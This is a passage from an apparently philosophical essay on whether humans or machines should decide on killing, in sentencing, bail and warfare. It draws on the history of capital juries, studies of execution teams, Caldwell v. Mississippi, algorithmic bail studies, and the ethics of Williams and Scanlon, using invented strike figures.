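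Other historians explain the rule differently. Barbara Shapiro traces it to ideas about evidence that philosophers, theologians and lawyers developed in the seventeenth century. On her reading, a judge who asked jurors for a "satisfied conscience" was telling them how sure of the facts they had to be. John Langbein connects the rule with the arrival of defence lawyers in ordinary trials. Neither explanation rules out fear of damnation, but jurors left few records of what they felt, so it is hard to know how much the fear mattered.

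Whitman's juror is also an imperfect example for critics of delegation because, although he took his task very seriously, he was thinking largely about what would happen to himself.

### The blank round

When Utah executes a prisoner by firing squad, five officers shoot, and one of the rifles holds a round that cannot kill. The officers aren't told which. At Ronnie Lee Gardner's execution in 2010, that round was reportedly a wax bullet rather than a blank, because an experienced shooter can recognize a blank by its weaker recoil. Each officer has a four-in-five chance of having fired a real bullet, so the arrangement gives him little more than some doubt. A jury that saw a one-in-five chance that a man had not fired would have to acquit him. South Carolina's shooters had no such doubt when they executed Brad Sigmon in March 2025, because all three volunteers fired live rounds.

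In the 1980s Fred Leuchter, who sold execution equipment to American prisons, built a lethal injection machine for two operators. Both pressed a button, and a computer picked which button worked. The machine kept no record of the choice, so nobody, including the operators, could know which of them had caused the death. This was not delegation in the sense used here, because a jury and a judge had already decided that the prisoner would die.

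Texas divided the task between people for a similar purpose. Sara Rimer reported in the *New York Times* in 2000 that the warden, Jim Willett, stood at the head of the man strapped to the gurney and signalled to an anonymous executioner in the next room to inject the drugs.

Measures that make executions easier for the staff can harm the prisoner. The usual injection at the time contained three drugs, one of which, pancuronium bromide, paralyses the body. According to Human Rights Watch's *So Long as They Die*, its only apparent purpose was to keep the prisoner still. That spared the witnesses and the execution team the sight of convulsions, and officials the trouble that would follow a visibly inhumane execution. If the anaesthetic had failed, the paralysis would also have hidden the prisoner's agony. At least thirty states had banned drugs of this type for putting down animals.

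### What execution teams told researchers

Michael Osofsky began interviewing prison guards in Louisiana while he was still at school. He later worked with the Stanford psychologists Albert Bandura and Philip Zimbardo on *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (2005), which compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern states. La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables* gives the number of interviews as 246.

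The researchers asked people how far they agreed with 19 statements, including that the Bible teaches that murder must be avenged, that murderers have lost the right to live because of the nature of their crimes, and that executions now keep suffering to a minimum. They used the answers to score the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement that Bandura had identified.

| Group | Part in the execution | Moral disengagement |
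|---|---|---|
| Execution team | Carried it out | Highest, including justifications, disowned responsibility and dehumanization |
| Support team | Comforted the prisoner and the families | Rejected it most strongly |
| Other guards | None | Rejected it, but less strongly than the support team |

Bandura's *Moral Disengagement in State Executions* reports that support staff became more morally disengaged as they took part in more executions. He attributes this to their hearing victims' families describe the murders. He also describes how the teams divided the work of strapping the prisoner down, with one officer for each leg, two for the arms and torso, and one for the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California who had strapped down legs at 126 executions said he was not the executioner, because he "never pulled the trigger".

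The comparison cannot establish that killing people made these officers disengage. Officers who already approved of executions may have been more willing to join the team, and those who were troubled by the work may have left. The questionnaire also does not reliably distinguish excuses from reasons. Someone who has thought hard about murder and sincerely believes that it deserves death would agree with several of the statements and score as disengaged.

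Other evidence is scarce. *It's Not Gonna Leave Any Scars*, a study of how team members cope, notes that researchers struggle to get access to them and identifies only one earlier ethnography of how the teams work.

The study is still evidence against the hope that involving humans will preserve the gravity of killing. These officers stood beside the prisoner and touched him, but the prison had divided the work so that none of them needed to feel that he was killing anyone, and most seem not to have felt it. Not all of them were comfortable with this. One told the researchers that his first execution had affected him but the next few had not. He said "It affected me that it didn't affect me" and described this as the hardest part.

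Jurors are further from the death chamber than executioners and can shift responsibility to more people. Bandura, citing the psychologist Craig Haney, writes that jurors tend to believe their instructions compelled a death sentence and to say that appeal judges will really decide. He also quotes a retiring warden who told Rimer that there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to see who started the injection. The warden was guessing, though he had seen more jurors and executioners than most people have.

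### Caldwell v. Mississippi

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a small grocery store while robbing it. A Mississippi jury convicted him and then had to choose between death and life in prison. His lawyers asked for mercy and told the jurors that they had "an awesome responsibility" because his life rested in their hands. The prosecutor called this terribly unfair and told the jurors that their decision was not final because the state's supreme court would review it automatically. The trial judge agreed with him in front of the jury. The jurors chose death, and the state supreme court split four to four on the sentence, which left it standing.

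In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence by five votes to three. The Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments, and the Court had already read this to require special reliability in decisions to impose death. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a death sentence cannot stand if the state led the person who decided on it to believe that the responsibility lay elsewhere.

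He reasoned that jurors who believed this might leave the decision to the appeal court. But an appeal court works from a written record and presumes that the jury was right, so it would not make the decision either. As the Mississippi judges who dissented had put it, "There is no appellate mercy." Caldwell could therefore die without anyone having decided that he should. Jurors who were unsure might also vote for death to express their horror at the crime, trusting the appeal judges to correct them.

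Marshall also noticed that the state supreme court would review the sentence only if it was death, so a juror who wanted to hand the decision to someone else could do so only by voting for death. Many jurors would want to hand it over, because the task is unfamiliar and unpleasant, and supreme court justices seem to have a better right to perform it.

The ruling was narrower than this reasoning. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote because the prosecutor's remarks were inaccurate and misleading, but she wrote separately that the constitution does not forbid accurate information about what happens after sentencing. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting with two others, would have let Caldwell's sentence stand even if he had accepted the principle. A year later, in *Moore v. Blackburn* (1986), the court declined to hear the case of a prisoner who said his jury had been misled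 in the same way. Marshall dissented from that refusal, which decided nothing about the rule.

Later decisions limited the rule against misleading jurors about their responsibility for a death sentence. In *Dugger v. Adams* (1989) the Supreme Court held that remarks break the rule only if they misdescribe the jury's role under local law, and in *Sawyer v. Smith* (1990) it held that prisoners whose ordinary appeals had ended before 1985 could not rely on the rule. In *Romano v. Oklahoma* (1994) the jurors had heard that another jury had sentenced the same man to death for a different murder, and they might well have felt that less depended on their decision. The court upheld the sentence because nobody had misled them about their role. American law therefore forbids a state to deceive jurors about their responsibility but does not require that jurors feel responsible.

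### A sentencer who relies on a machine

Suppose a state gives jurors a program that has analysed the whole trial and recommends life or death, and the prosecutor tells them that it is more reliable than any jury. If the law leaves the choice to the jurors, he may not add that the program has settled the matter, because that would misdescribe their role. But the state could change the law so that the jurors only advise and the program decides. Telling them so would then be accurate, and O'Connor's objection would no longer apply. For decades Florida had a similar arrangement with a judge in the program's place. Its juries gave only advisory verdicts, and the judge imposed the sentence.

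An older decision, *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), would cause the state more trouble. The court struck down automatic death sentences for first-degree murder because they treated the people convicted as a "faceless, undifferentiated mass". That law resembled the colonel's target profile, but a program could use far more information about each prisoner, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

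Marshall's own reasons give critics of delegation only limited support. He valued jurors' sense of responsibility mostly because he thought that jurors without it would send the wrong people to their deaths, and that the appeal court would not catch the mistake. If a program chose better than jurors do, that argument would favour using the program.

But it is hard to say what "better" means here. An investigator can discover that a driver was carrying pipes, and a DNA test can show that a prisoner did not commit the crime, but no test can show that jurors should have spared a guilty man. A program might be more consistent than juries, or might predict what most of them would do, but neither would make it right about whether he deserves mercy. The assumption that the machine makes fewer wrongful decisions is easy to understand when applied to guilt, but applying it to sentences means assuming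 that someone knows the correct one.

Courts have already faced a milder form of this problem. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the Wisconsin judge had looked at a score from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may look at such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must explain what else supports the sentence. This keeps the judge accountable, but it can't establish that the decision was her own, because she can form her view from the score and then write down other reasons.

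### Whoever judges should be liable to be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a defence of human judges that is meant to hold even if machines become better at judging. They expect the usual defence, that people catch disastrous errors which machines miss, to weaken as the technology improves, so they base theirs on equality. In a democracy, they argue, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts a man of theft this year could stand trial for theft next year. She judges him knowing that their places could be exchanged, and they think this gives judgement a sense of "there but for the grace of god". A machine cannot go to prison, so it cannot judge on these terms. They accept that the law will be ready for robot judges if robots come to stand trial as defendants.

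This argument differs in kind from the three claimed losses because it concerns the judge's relation to the accused. A juror meets the condition by being liable to prosecution herself, even if she never thinks about it. The liability can also be rather theoretical. A judge with a house and a salary could in principle be charged with sleeping in a doorway, but she knows she never will be.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. It may be necessary only while judges are human. For example, if role-reversibility is partly meant to stop judges from making harsh rules that they will never suffer under, a machine that gains nothing from harshness may not need the same restraint.

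Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, answer that their argument does not depend on results. They connect it with a tradition running from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca, and argue that being vulnerable to judgement makes mercy possible. They believe a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody can automate it, even in principle.

Much of this argument depends on what counts as mercy. Engineers can build software that recommends shorter prison sentences, just as they could build a weapon that spares bathing men. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez could reply that this is leniency, and that mercy has to come from someone who could have been in the prisoner's place. That seems to fit what people usually mean by the word. But a prisoner who goes home two years early may not care about the difference, so Henderson and Brennan-Marquez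 still have to explain why a society should care about it.

The argument probably does not carry over to war. An infantryman is exposed to attack by the people he shoots at, but a drone crew at a distant base mostly is not, so role-reversibility would count against drones almost as much as against autonomous weapons. Role-reversibility is also an ideal for citizens who govern themselves together, which enemies do not do.

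### Bail judges and the cost of a mistake

A bail judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The newspapers may print her name if she releases a man who then attacks somebody, but no one will ever find out if she jails a man who would have harmed nobody. The burden she feels may therefore have little to do with how serious it is to lock a person up.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies what happens when judges share that burden with software. Judges in Kentucky already saw a program's prediction of how likely each defendant was to misbehave before trial. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation, but only when the risk score fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023). This let Albright separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the prediction. In marginal cases, a lenient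 recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%.

Albright suggests that the advice reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. If a defendant they released went on to hurt someone, they could point to the recommendation. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because they show what judges did but not why. A busy judge might also treat a recommendation as the normal thing to do. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* sets out Albright's four degrees of reliance on software: no information from it, predictions, predictions with recommendations, and rules that dictate the outcome. The Kentucky judges had moved only from the second to the third.

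If Albright is right, responsibility had been making these judges harsher, and taking some of it away made them more lenient. That is the opposite of what critics of delegation predict. A decider's reluctance protects the defendant only if she is reluctant to harm *him*, and deciders may instead be afraid for themselves. Whitman's juror feared for his soul, which pushed him towards acquittal, but a bail judge may fear for her job, which pushes her towards jail.

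American judges who face election feel this pressure more as the vote approaches. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have done little for safety. Greater accountability to voters led judges to rely more on the software, which is not evidence that they considered any defendant more carefully.

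Interviews suggest a further use for such programs. Sino Esthappan, a graduate student at Northwestern University, spoke to judges at length about risk scores and had expected to find "a story about humans versus technology". But The Verge's headline was *Judges are using algorithms to justify doing what they already want*. A judge who does this still makes the decision herself, but she has a better way to avoid answering for it.

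### Time, reasons and appeals

An officer supervising a hundred drones may have half a minute for each target. A jury in a murder trial can take days, and the defendant is in custody, so a machine's speed is worth very little. A human veto could therefore be a real decision in court even if it would be a formality in battle. But bail hearings often last a few minutes, and most American convictions come from guilty pleas that no jury considers. In those cases the judge's position is closer to the officer's.

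Many courts also require judges to give reasons. A judge who had sentenced the farmer could tell his brother why, which the colonel could not do. Writing out her reasons is partly how a judge finds out whether they are sound. Software may soon write better explanations than many judges do, but a judge who signs its draft is answerable for reasons she hasn't tested in this way, and over the years she may lose the skill.

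Appeals protect people against mistakes by humans or machines, so they provide much of what a human decider was supposed to guarantee. A prisoner sentenced by an accurate machine could still challenge the evidence and have someone reply to him. But if the Mississippi dissenters were right, he could not get mercy from an ordinary appeal. *Caldwell* also shows that a later safeguard can make the people who decide earlier feel less responsible. A governor's power to commute a sentence is closer to the officer's power to hold fire than an appeal is, and a governor has months to decide whether to use it.

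The case for a human decider is stronger in court than in war because sentencing someone involves blaming him. Killing the driver of the truck stops the rockets whether or not anybody blames him. In a jury trial, twelve people assign blame on behalf of everyone else, and it is difficult to see how a community could condemn a man if none of its members had considered what he did. This reason applies more to the sentence than to the facts, which a machine might establish better than a jury.

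A court could therefore let software block a conviction or a death sentence but never impose one, much as Kentucky's recommendations pointed only towards leniency. An innocent defendant would get most of the benefit of the software's accuracy, and only people could condemn. The danger Marshall described would arise here too, because jurors who knew that the software would catch their mistakes might convict a man they were not sure was guilty.

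Human deciders can at least come to think they were wrong. Verdict's *The Weight of Capital Punishment on Jurors, Justices, Governors, & Executioners* (2013) reports that Justice John Paul Stevens voted to bring back the death penalty in 1976 and concluded in 2008, after more than a thousand executions, that it was unconstitutional. Justice Lewis Powell wrote the 5–4 opinion in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), which upheld a Georgia death sentence despite statistics on racial bias. In 1991, the year Georgia executed Warren McCleskey, the retired Powell said he had come to think that capital punishment should be abolished because "it serves no purpose".

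## Whether preserving human agency can justify more deaths

Justice Powell's change of mind did not help Warren McCleskey. A decider with a conscience may come to regret a decision, but by then it has already harmed someone else. If a machine would wrongly kill fewer people than a human would, those who want to keep human deciders have to explain what justifies the additional deaths.

Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and human crews wrongly kill 10 people in every 100 strikes while machines wrongly kill 6. In this invented example, human crews would kill 100 innocent people and machines would kill 60. A critic of machine deciders might still favor human crews, despite the 40 additional deaths, because deciding is good for the decider, because people must never hand over the decision to kill regardless of the result, or because human deciders save more lives in the long run.

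### Moral self-indulgence

Vallor holds that soldiers who no longer make these choices have lost something even if civilians suffer no more than before. She accepts that a fall in civilian deaths must count in a moral assessment of the weapons, but she does not say how many deaths preserving the soldiers' skill could justify. Soldiers who make these choices also risk moral injury. Even if an officer is better off on balance when she decides, the farmer with the irrigation pipes may die so that she can have a better life.

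Many people would call this *moral self-indulgence*, caring more about keeping one's own conduct or character clean than about the people affected. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams denies that the charge fits everyone who, for moral reasons, does something that leaves people worse off. A man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be foolish, but he is hardly self-indulgent. Someone devoted to the general welfare can be self-indulgent, however, if he abandons a person who depends on him and cares mainly about seeing himself as a benefactor.

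On this account, the fault lies in what the person is concerned with. A self-indulgent man thinks about his own generosity and enjoys expressing it, where a generous man would think about the person who needs help. Williams contrasts a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who wants to see himself as a great Tristan.

By this test, an officer who insists on watching the truck because a boy might climb in is not self-indulgent, even if she is wrong about how well the machine would do. She would be self-indulgent if she knew the machine would spare more people and still insisted, just to remain someone who finds killing hard. Most critics of delegation are not officers, so they are not protecting their own virtue. But if they want to keep crews only so that the crews stay virtuous, they are asking the army to attend to the crews' character rather than to the farmer.

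Scharre's question about what sort of people we would be if machines bore the burden of war is harder to classify, because "we" includes the person asking. Williams thinks a similar phrase, "not through me", which people use when they refuse to do an evil that others will do anyway, does not express any particular motive. The speaker may be afraid of pollution, or proud, or simply unwilling to do such a thing to anyone. Readers who share Scharre's unease because people might die unnoticed are thinking about the dead, but those who mainly want to go on thinking well of themselves are open to the charge.

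Williams also offers critics a partial defence, arguing that a society cannot have generous and affectionate people who always do what maximises total welfare, because their thoughts and feelings will sometimes lead them to act differently. If an army wants officers who find killing hard, some will hesitate when they should fire, and people will die as a result. This is a good reason not to condemn an officer who hesitates, but a weaker reason to give her the decision, since the army can value her character and still choose whichever decider causes fewer deaths.

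### Comparing complaints

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, he tests a principle by comparing individuals' objections one by one, without adding them together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Ann has the strongest claim no matter how many people would have headaches.

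The farmer loses his life if crews decide, while an officer loses a skill, or the sense of having faced what she did, if machines decide. Her objection is not trivial, but his is much stronger, even if ten thousand officers share hers. An honest army would have to tell his brother that it did not use a weapon that kills fewer farmers because it wanted its officers to stay good at deciding whom to kill. The brother would probably not accept this, and his refusal would seem reasonable.

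Machines and people make different mistakes, so some of the 60 people the machines kill would have survived under human crews. Each of them has as strong an objection to machines as the farmer has to crews. Scanlon has allowed numbers to break such ties, which would favour the machines. A critic might want the officers' skill to break the tie instead, but it would be strange to let a skill decide which group lives while ignoring that one group has 40 more people.

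Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, writes that he may well have made a mistake in building a specific moral theory on the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to others. But he still calls the idea appealing, and the reply to the farmer's brother depends on little more than that idea.

### Whether risk or consent changes the answer

Nobody knows in advance which farmer will die, and people accept many policies that are certain to kill someone. Cities allow driving, for example, although some careful driver will eventually kill a pedestrian. If that pedestrian's objection were decisive, no city could allow driving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why most philosophers in this tradition, including Scanlon, now give weight to people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*), and some combine these with the results afterwards (*ex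 post*).

Rüger explains the difference with a case from Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends the ex ante approach. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. A riskier vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of no protection, so about a thousand die. Judged by results, the first vaccine is better, because no child suffers anything as bad as death. But the riskier one gives each child better prospects. Someone choosing only for the sake of one child, Ann, would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death to save her leg, and the same reasoning applies to every other child.

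Judging by prospects seems to help critics of delegation. If the army's strikes take place in a district of 100,000 people, the 40 extra deaths from using human crews raise each resident's risk of death by 1 in 2,500. On a scale where 10 is a life in full health and 0 is death, that added risk lowers a resident's expected score by 0.004 points. An officer who is certain to be even 0.01 points worse off without her skill would have a stronger complaint than any resident.

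But Frick's main argument works because the same child runs the risk and gets the benefit, whereas in the district the residents run the risk and the officers benefit. A closer parallel is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life, lives under a flight path and is killed by debris falling from an aircraft. Even before the accident, he had nothing to gain from air travel. One reply is that Jeb benefits from a society in which everyone, including him, is free to live as they choose, but a foreign army cannot say this to the people it may bomb.

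Rüger also argues that it should not matter whether anyone knows who the victim will be. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of thicker glass. A bystander must let him either shoot the hostage behind ordinary glass, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, who will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce the value of their lives to 9.5 points. If the bystander can see that Zeta is behind the ordinary glass, she should save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if she lets the one die (9.62 points against 9.52). Rüger sees no reason why opaque boxes should change what she ought to do. If he is right, an army cannot excuse the forty additional deaths on the grounds that it did not know who would die.

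Another way to judge fairly is to imagine choosing without knowing which person you will be, as John Rawls proposed for the principles of a just society. Suppose 200 officers would lose their skill. Someone who could be any of the officers or residents is five times as likely to be one of those 200 as one of the 40 additional dead. If she simply weighed the chances, she would choose human crews only if losing the skill were at least a fifth as bad as dying.

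The answer would change if the people bearing the risk actually consented to it. Citizens might accept a slightly higher risk from their own army's human soldiers, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. But they would do so for their own safety, not for an officer's conscience, and the people most at risk in a foreign war usually have no say.

### Jim and the captives

Some critics would refuse to weigh human agency against lives at all. They think a person must not hand a killing over to a machine, however many lives that would save, much as nobody can send a machine to apologise for them.

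Williams may seem to support their view. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he describes a botanist called Jim who arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to let Jim shoot one of the captives and to free the rest if he does. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives beg Jim to accept.

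A *utilitarian*, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, thinks it obvious that Jim should shoot. Williams objects to how easily the utilitarian reaches this conclusion. For the utilitarian, Jim is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so it makes no difference in itself whether he or Pedro does the killing. Williams thinks each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. He says that demanding that a man treat his deepest convictions as one more item in the sum attacks his integrity. Yet he supposes the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, and remarks that the captives "quite properly, have no interest" in Jim's integrity.

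The farmer has no interest in the officer's integrity either, but the cases are otherwise very different. Jim would preserve his integrity by refusing to kill, whereas critics of delegation want the officer to do the killing herself. If Jim's scruple applies to her at all, it gives her a reason to delegate the strike or not carry it out.

The case also depends on Pedro, because Williams wants to protect the distinction between what Jim does and what another man, with plans of his own, does after Jim refuses. When a government chooses between crews and machines, there is no other agent in Pedro's role. The government carries out the strikes either way and is responsible for the wrongful deaths, whether there are 100 or 60, so a special responsibility for one's own acts gives it no reason to choose the higher number.

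Governments also act for other people. Williams's essay on self-indulgence sets aside decisions people make in a public capacity. The public trusts officials to achieve results that may involve distasteful acts, and he thinks it is a real question whether an official's own moral judgement should play any role. A minister who kept human crews because she could not bear to delegate killing to machines would have to explain why her feelings should decide a question about other people's lives.

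Another example in *Utilitarianism For and Against* applies to some people who work on weapons. George, a chemist with small children and no job, opposes chemical and biological warfare. An older colleague can get him a job researching such weapons, and if George refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Williams thinks it would be wrong to conclude that George should accept. An engineer who refuses to build autonomous weapons, even though a less careful colleague will build them instead, is in much the same position and has a good claim to be left alone. But his refusal doesn't settle which weapons the army should choose.

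### A duty that gives way

Philosophers call a duty *deontological* if it can hold even when breaking it would have better results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes *agent-centred* theories of such duties, under which each person should keep their "own moral house in order". It also reports a basic worry that this focus on the self is morally unattractive.

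A duty not to delegate is difficult to derive from agent-centred theories, because whether they forbid intending an innocent person's death or causing it, they do not make delegating worse than deciding. Neither a crew that mistakes pipes for rockets nor a colonel who sets up a weapon intends such a death. The crew does cause the farmer's death, and so does the colonel if her weapon is only a tool. If the weapon were an agent in its own right, she would merely have enabled it to kill, which theories that forbid causing death treat as less serious.

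A critic can still say that anyone who kills must do it in person. It then matters who the killer owes this duty to. If an officer owes it to the residents of the district, they could release her from it, as the captives in effect release Jim, and many would presumably do so to lower their risk of dying. If she owes it to God, as a Catholic might say, the residents cannot release her. But a government would need some further reason to make people die for a belief they do not share.

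According to *threshold deontology*, also called moderate deontology, people may break a moral constraint if keeping it would have sufficiently bad consequences. The philosopher Tyler Cook defends this as a properly deontological view and cites critiques by Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis. One difficulty is that any exact threshold looks arbitrary, since it is hard to see why saving 100 lives should justify breaking a constraint if saving 99 does not.

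With delegation, it is also unclear which lives to count. If machines save 40 lives in every 1,000 strikes and the duty gives way once they would save 100, the army would have to use human crews in a war of 2,400 strikes but could use machines in a war of 2,500. It might not know until late in the war how many strikes there would be. A proportional threshold would avoid this problem, but it would treat saving two people out of five the same as saving 40,000 out of 100,000.

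The worse the forbidden act, the higher the threshold should be. Plausibly, only an enormous number of lives could justify torturing an innocent person. Letting a machine decide whether to kill a lawful target seems a much smaller wrong, if it is wrong at all, so fewer lives should be enough to outweigh it. Leveringhaus concedes something similar when he says that saving enough lives could justify giving up mercy. Someone who thinks the duty is absolute can reject this, but must then defend accepting any number of additional deaths.

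### Lives saved later

The remaining defence of human deciders is that their agency is a public good. If people in the chain of command who are practised at these decisions and reluctant to kill prevent enough deaths, losing them could eventually cause more deaths than the machines prevent. The army could then give the farmer's brother a much better answer, that it kept human crews to protect people like him.

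In the invented example, the machines' saving of 40 lives could disappear in either of these ways:

- **More strikes.** If killing becomes easier, the army may do more of it. Machines that wrongly kill 6 people per 100 strikes reach 100 deaths after 1,667 strikes, so the saving vanishes if delegation multiplies the number of strikes by 1.67.
- **A disaster.** Suppose practised people would have stopped a disaster that kills 500, roughly the highest estimate for My Lai. If delegation raises the chance of such a disaster by 8 percentage points, from 2% to 10% for example, the expected number of deaths rises by 40.

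Smaller effects can combine. If using machines multiplies the number of strikes by *m* and raises the chance of a disaster by *d*, machines cause fewer deaths only if 60*m* + 500*d* is less than 100.

| Strikes multiply by | Wrongful deaths in machine strikes | Added chance of disaster that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 8 percentage points |
| 1.3 | 78 | 4.4 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 90 | 2 percentage points |
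| 1.67 | 100 | None needed |

The example assumes that the additional strikes are as accurate as the others. They might be less accurate, because they would include strikes that a reluctant commander would have refused for lack of good intelligence. If 12 people died wrongly in every 100 additional strikes, about 333 of these strikes, rather than 667, would cancel the saving in lives. The example also leaves out the lives that some additional strikes might save by stopping rockets.

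Delegating the decision to kill to machines could also make disasters less likely. Hugh Thompson intervened at My Lai because human soldiers were murdering villagers. A machine that recognised the villagers as unarmed civilians would not have shot them in anger, although it might have shot them if someone had programmed it to.

### What anyone has measured

None of the research on drone crews, moral skill or dishonest delegation measured either the multiplier or the added chance of disaster. Even the error rates are hard to estimate. The Israeli army's sample check on Lavender, for example, does not show how often human analysts would have been wrong about the same people.

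Hovd's account of the American drone programme is some evidence that cheaper and less risky strikes lead to more of them. But officials' aims and the enemies they faced also changed, so we can't derive a multiplier for drones from it, let alone one for autonomous weapons. We also can't convert the results of the ladybird and dice experiments into a number of air strikes. For disasters, records of prevented massacres are too incomplete for us to judge whether 8 percentage points is far too high or far too low.

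Williams is sceptical of arguments from such remote effects. He says that claims about an act's effects on a person's character or on the public are usually very uncertain, and that some would hardly be accepted if they did not lead to the respectable moral answer. In his essay on self-indulgence, he adds that people confuse showing that something is possible with showing that it is likely, often because they want an argument from consequences to support a feeling that has other sources. A critic who would oppose autonomous weapons regardless of the multiplier's size is not basing that opposition on it.

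Williams does take one remote effect seriously: the tendency of people to think they may do what someone else has already done, even when their own situation is different. If an army with accurate machines delegates its strikes, armies with much worse machines may follow. Williams says this effect is real, even though it rests on a confusion. It is a good reason for a government to hesitate before delegating first, but it is unrelated to what delegation does to the government's own officers.

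### Learning on patients

Teaching hospitals appear to be a respectable precedent for the critics' position. They let trainee surgeons operate because surgeons have to learn, even though a trainee may be slower and clumsier than the consultant beside her. Studies of whether deaths rise each July, when American hospitals take on newly qualified doctors, have had mixed results. Any effect is hard to isolate, because teaching hospitals also tend to have more specialists and sicker patients.

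If training surgeons on patients adds a small risk, the patients who bear it also benefit, since the consultant who will take over if something goes wrong once learned on other patients. In this respect they are like people who accept the risks of traffic in a city where they also drive, and unlike Jeb under his flight path. Patients can also usually ask who will operate, and a senior surgeon is there to correct mistakes. The farmer did not agree to help anyone learn, and he may gain nothing if they do.

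The benefit to future patients, rather than to the trainee's character, must be what justifies the additional risk when a trainee operates. If a machine were going to perform every operation perfectly from next year and never break down, a trainee who operated this year could still develop patience, courage and a steady hand. But a hospital that put a patient at additional risk for that reason would be acting outrageously, because no future patient would need her skill. If the machine might fail during a power cut, the hospital would again have a reason to train some surgeons, even though the trainee's character would improve by the same amount in both cases.

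The comparison therefore supports giving human deciders practice only if that practice protects people later. How much practice they need also matters. A hospital that needed five surgeons ready for emergencies could not use that need to justify keeping its machine away from every patient.

### Vallor's proposal

Vallor would allow automated warfare only where human judgement is "consistently and gravely inadequate" and leads to morally intolerable mistakes. Soldiers would still have plenty of opportunity to practise their judgement elsewhere. She suggests that abandoning automation altogether might be ideal, but doubts that armies would give up such useful methods.

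Her proposal works well if people make most of their mistakes in one kind of strike. Suppose the 1,000 strikes divide as follows, again with invented figures:

| | Strikes | Wrongful deaths with people | Wrongful deaths with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| By day | 800 | 40 | 32 |
| By night | 200 | 60 | 28 |

Human deciders wrongly kill 30 people per 100 night strikes, which most observers would probably call gravely inadequate. If machines took over only the night strikes, the total would be 68 deaths. The army would save 32 of the 40 lives that full automation would save, and its officers would still make four-fifths of the decisions. The other 8 people would die so that officers could keep practicing during the day. To offset those deaths, the practice would have to lower the chance of a 500-death disaster by 1.6 percentage points.

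If mistakes are spread evenly, however, the proposal offers little guidance, because machines should then make every decision if 10 wrongful deaths per 100 strikes is gravely inadequate, and none if it isn't. The standard also leaves out how much better the machine is. Someone who makes one fatal mistake in a hundred decisions may not be gravely inadequate, but people at risk would still want to know if a machine made one in a thousand. And soldiers would practise their judgement on the easier cases, although disasters may require it in the hardest ones.

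### Cheaper ways to keep skill and responsibility

An army could instead have people decide a small share of strikes to keep them in practice. If they decided 50 of the 1,000, they would cause about 2 additional wrongful deaths instead of 40. The practice would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a 500-death disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. The army could reduce the additional deaths further by giving people the kinds of strike in which they do about as well as machines. Fifty decisions might not be enough practice, particularly if many crews had to share them. But critics who want people to decide all 1,000 strikes should explain what benefit the other 950 decisions would bring.

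The army could also let people choose every target and use the machine only to block strikes. If it prevented 4 of the 10 wrongful deaths in every 100 strikes, human crews would cause no more wrongful deaths than the machine alone, and a person would still have decided to kill each target. This depends on the machine making different mistakes from people, since it cannot catch a mistake it shares. It would also block some lawful attacks. Crews might check less carefully if they expected it to correct them, and the arrangement would be useless in combat too fast for a person to start the attack. Even so, the arrangement could preserve much of what critics value without putting the farmer at greater risk than the machine alone would.

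Training other people may be less promising. Vallor considers whether armies could develop moral skill in the engineers who program the weapons, but asks what practice would give them that skill. Engineers who reviewed wrongful strikes with experienced officers might learn something, though probably not how to judge an unfamiliar case quickly.

Accountability is easier to keep because it does not require a person to choose each target. An army could name the officer who answers for a target profile, publish how often the weapon kills the wrong person, and require that officer to meet the victims' families. Meeting the farmer's brother might also give the colonel some sense of authorship. If it didn't, the army would have to decide how many more deaths it would accept to preserve that feeling.

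### Whether the argument condemns precision weapons

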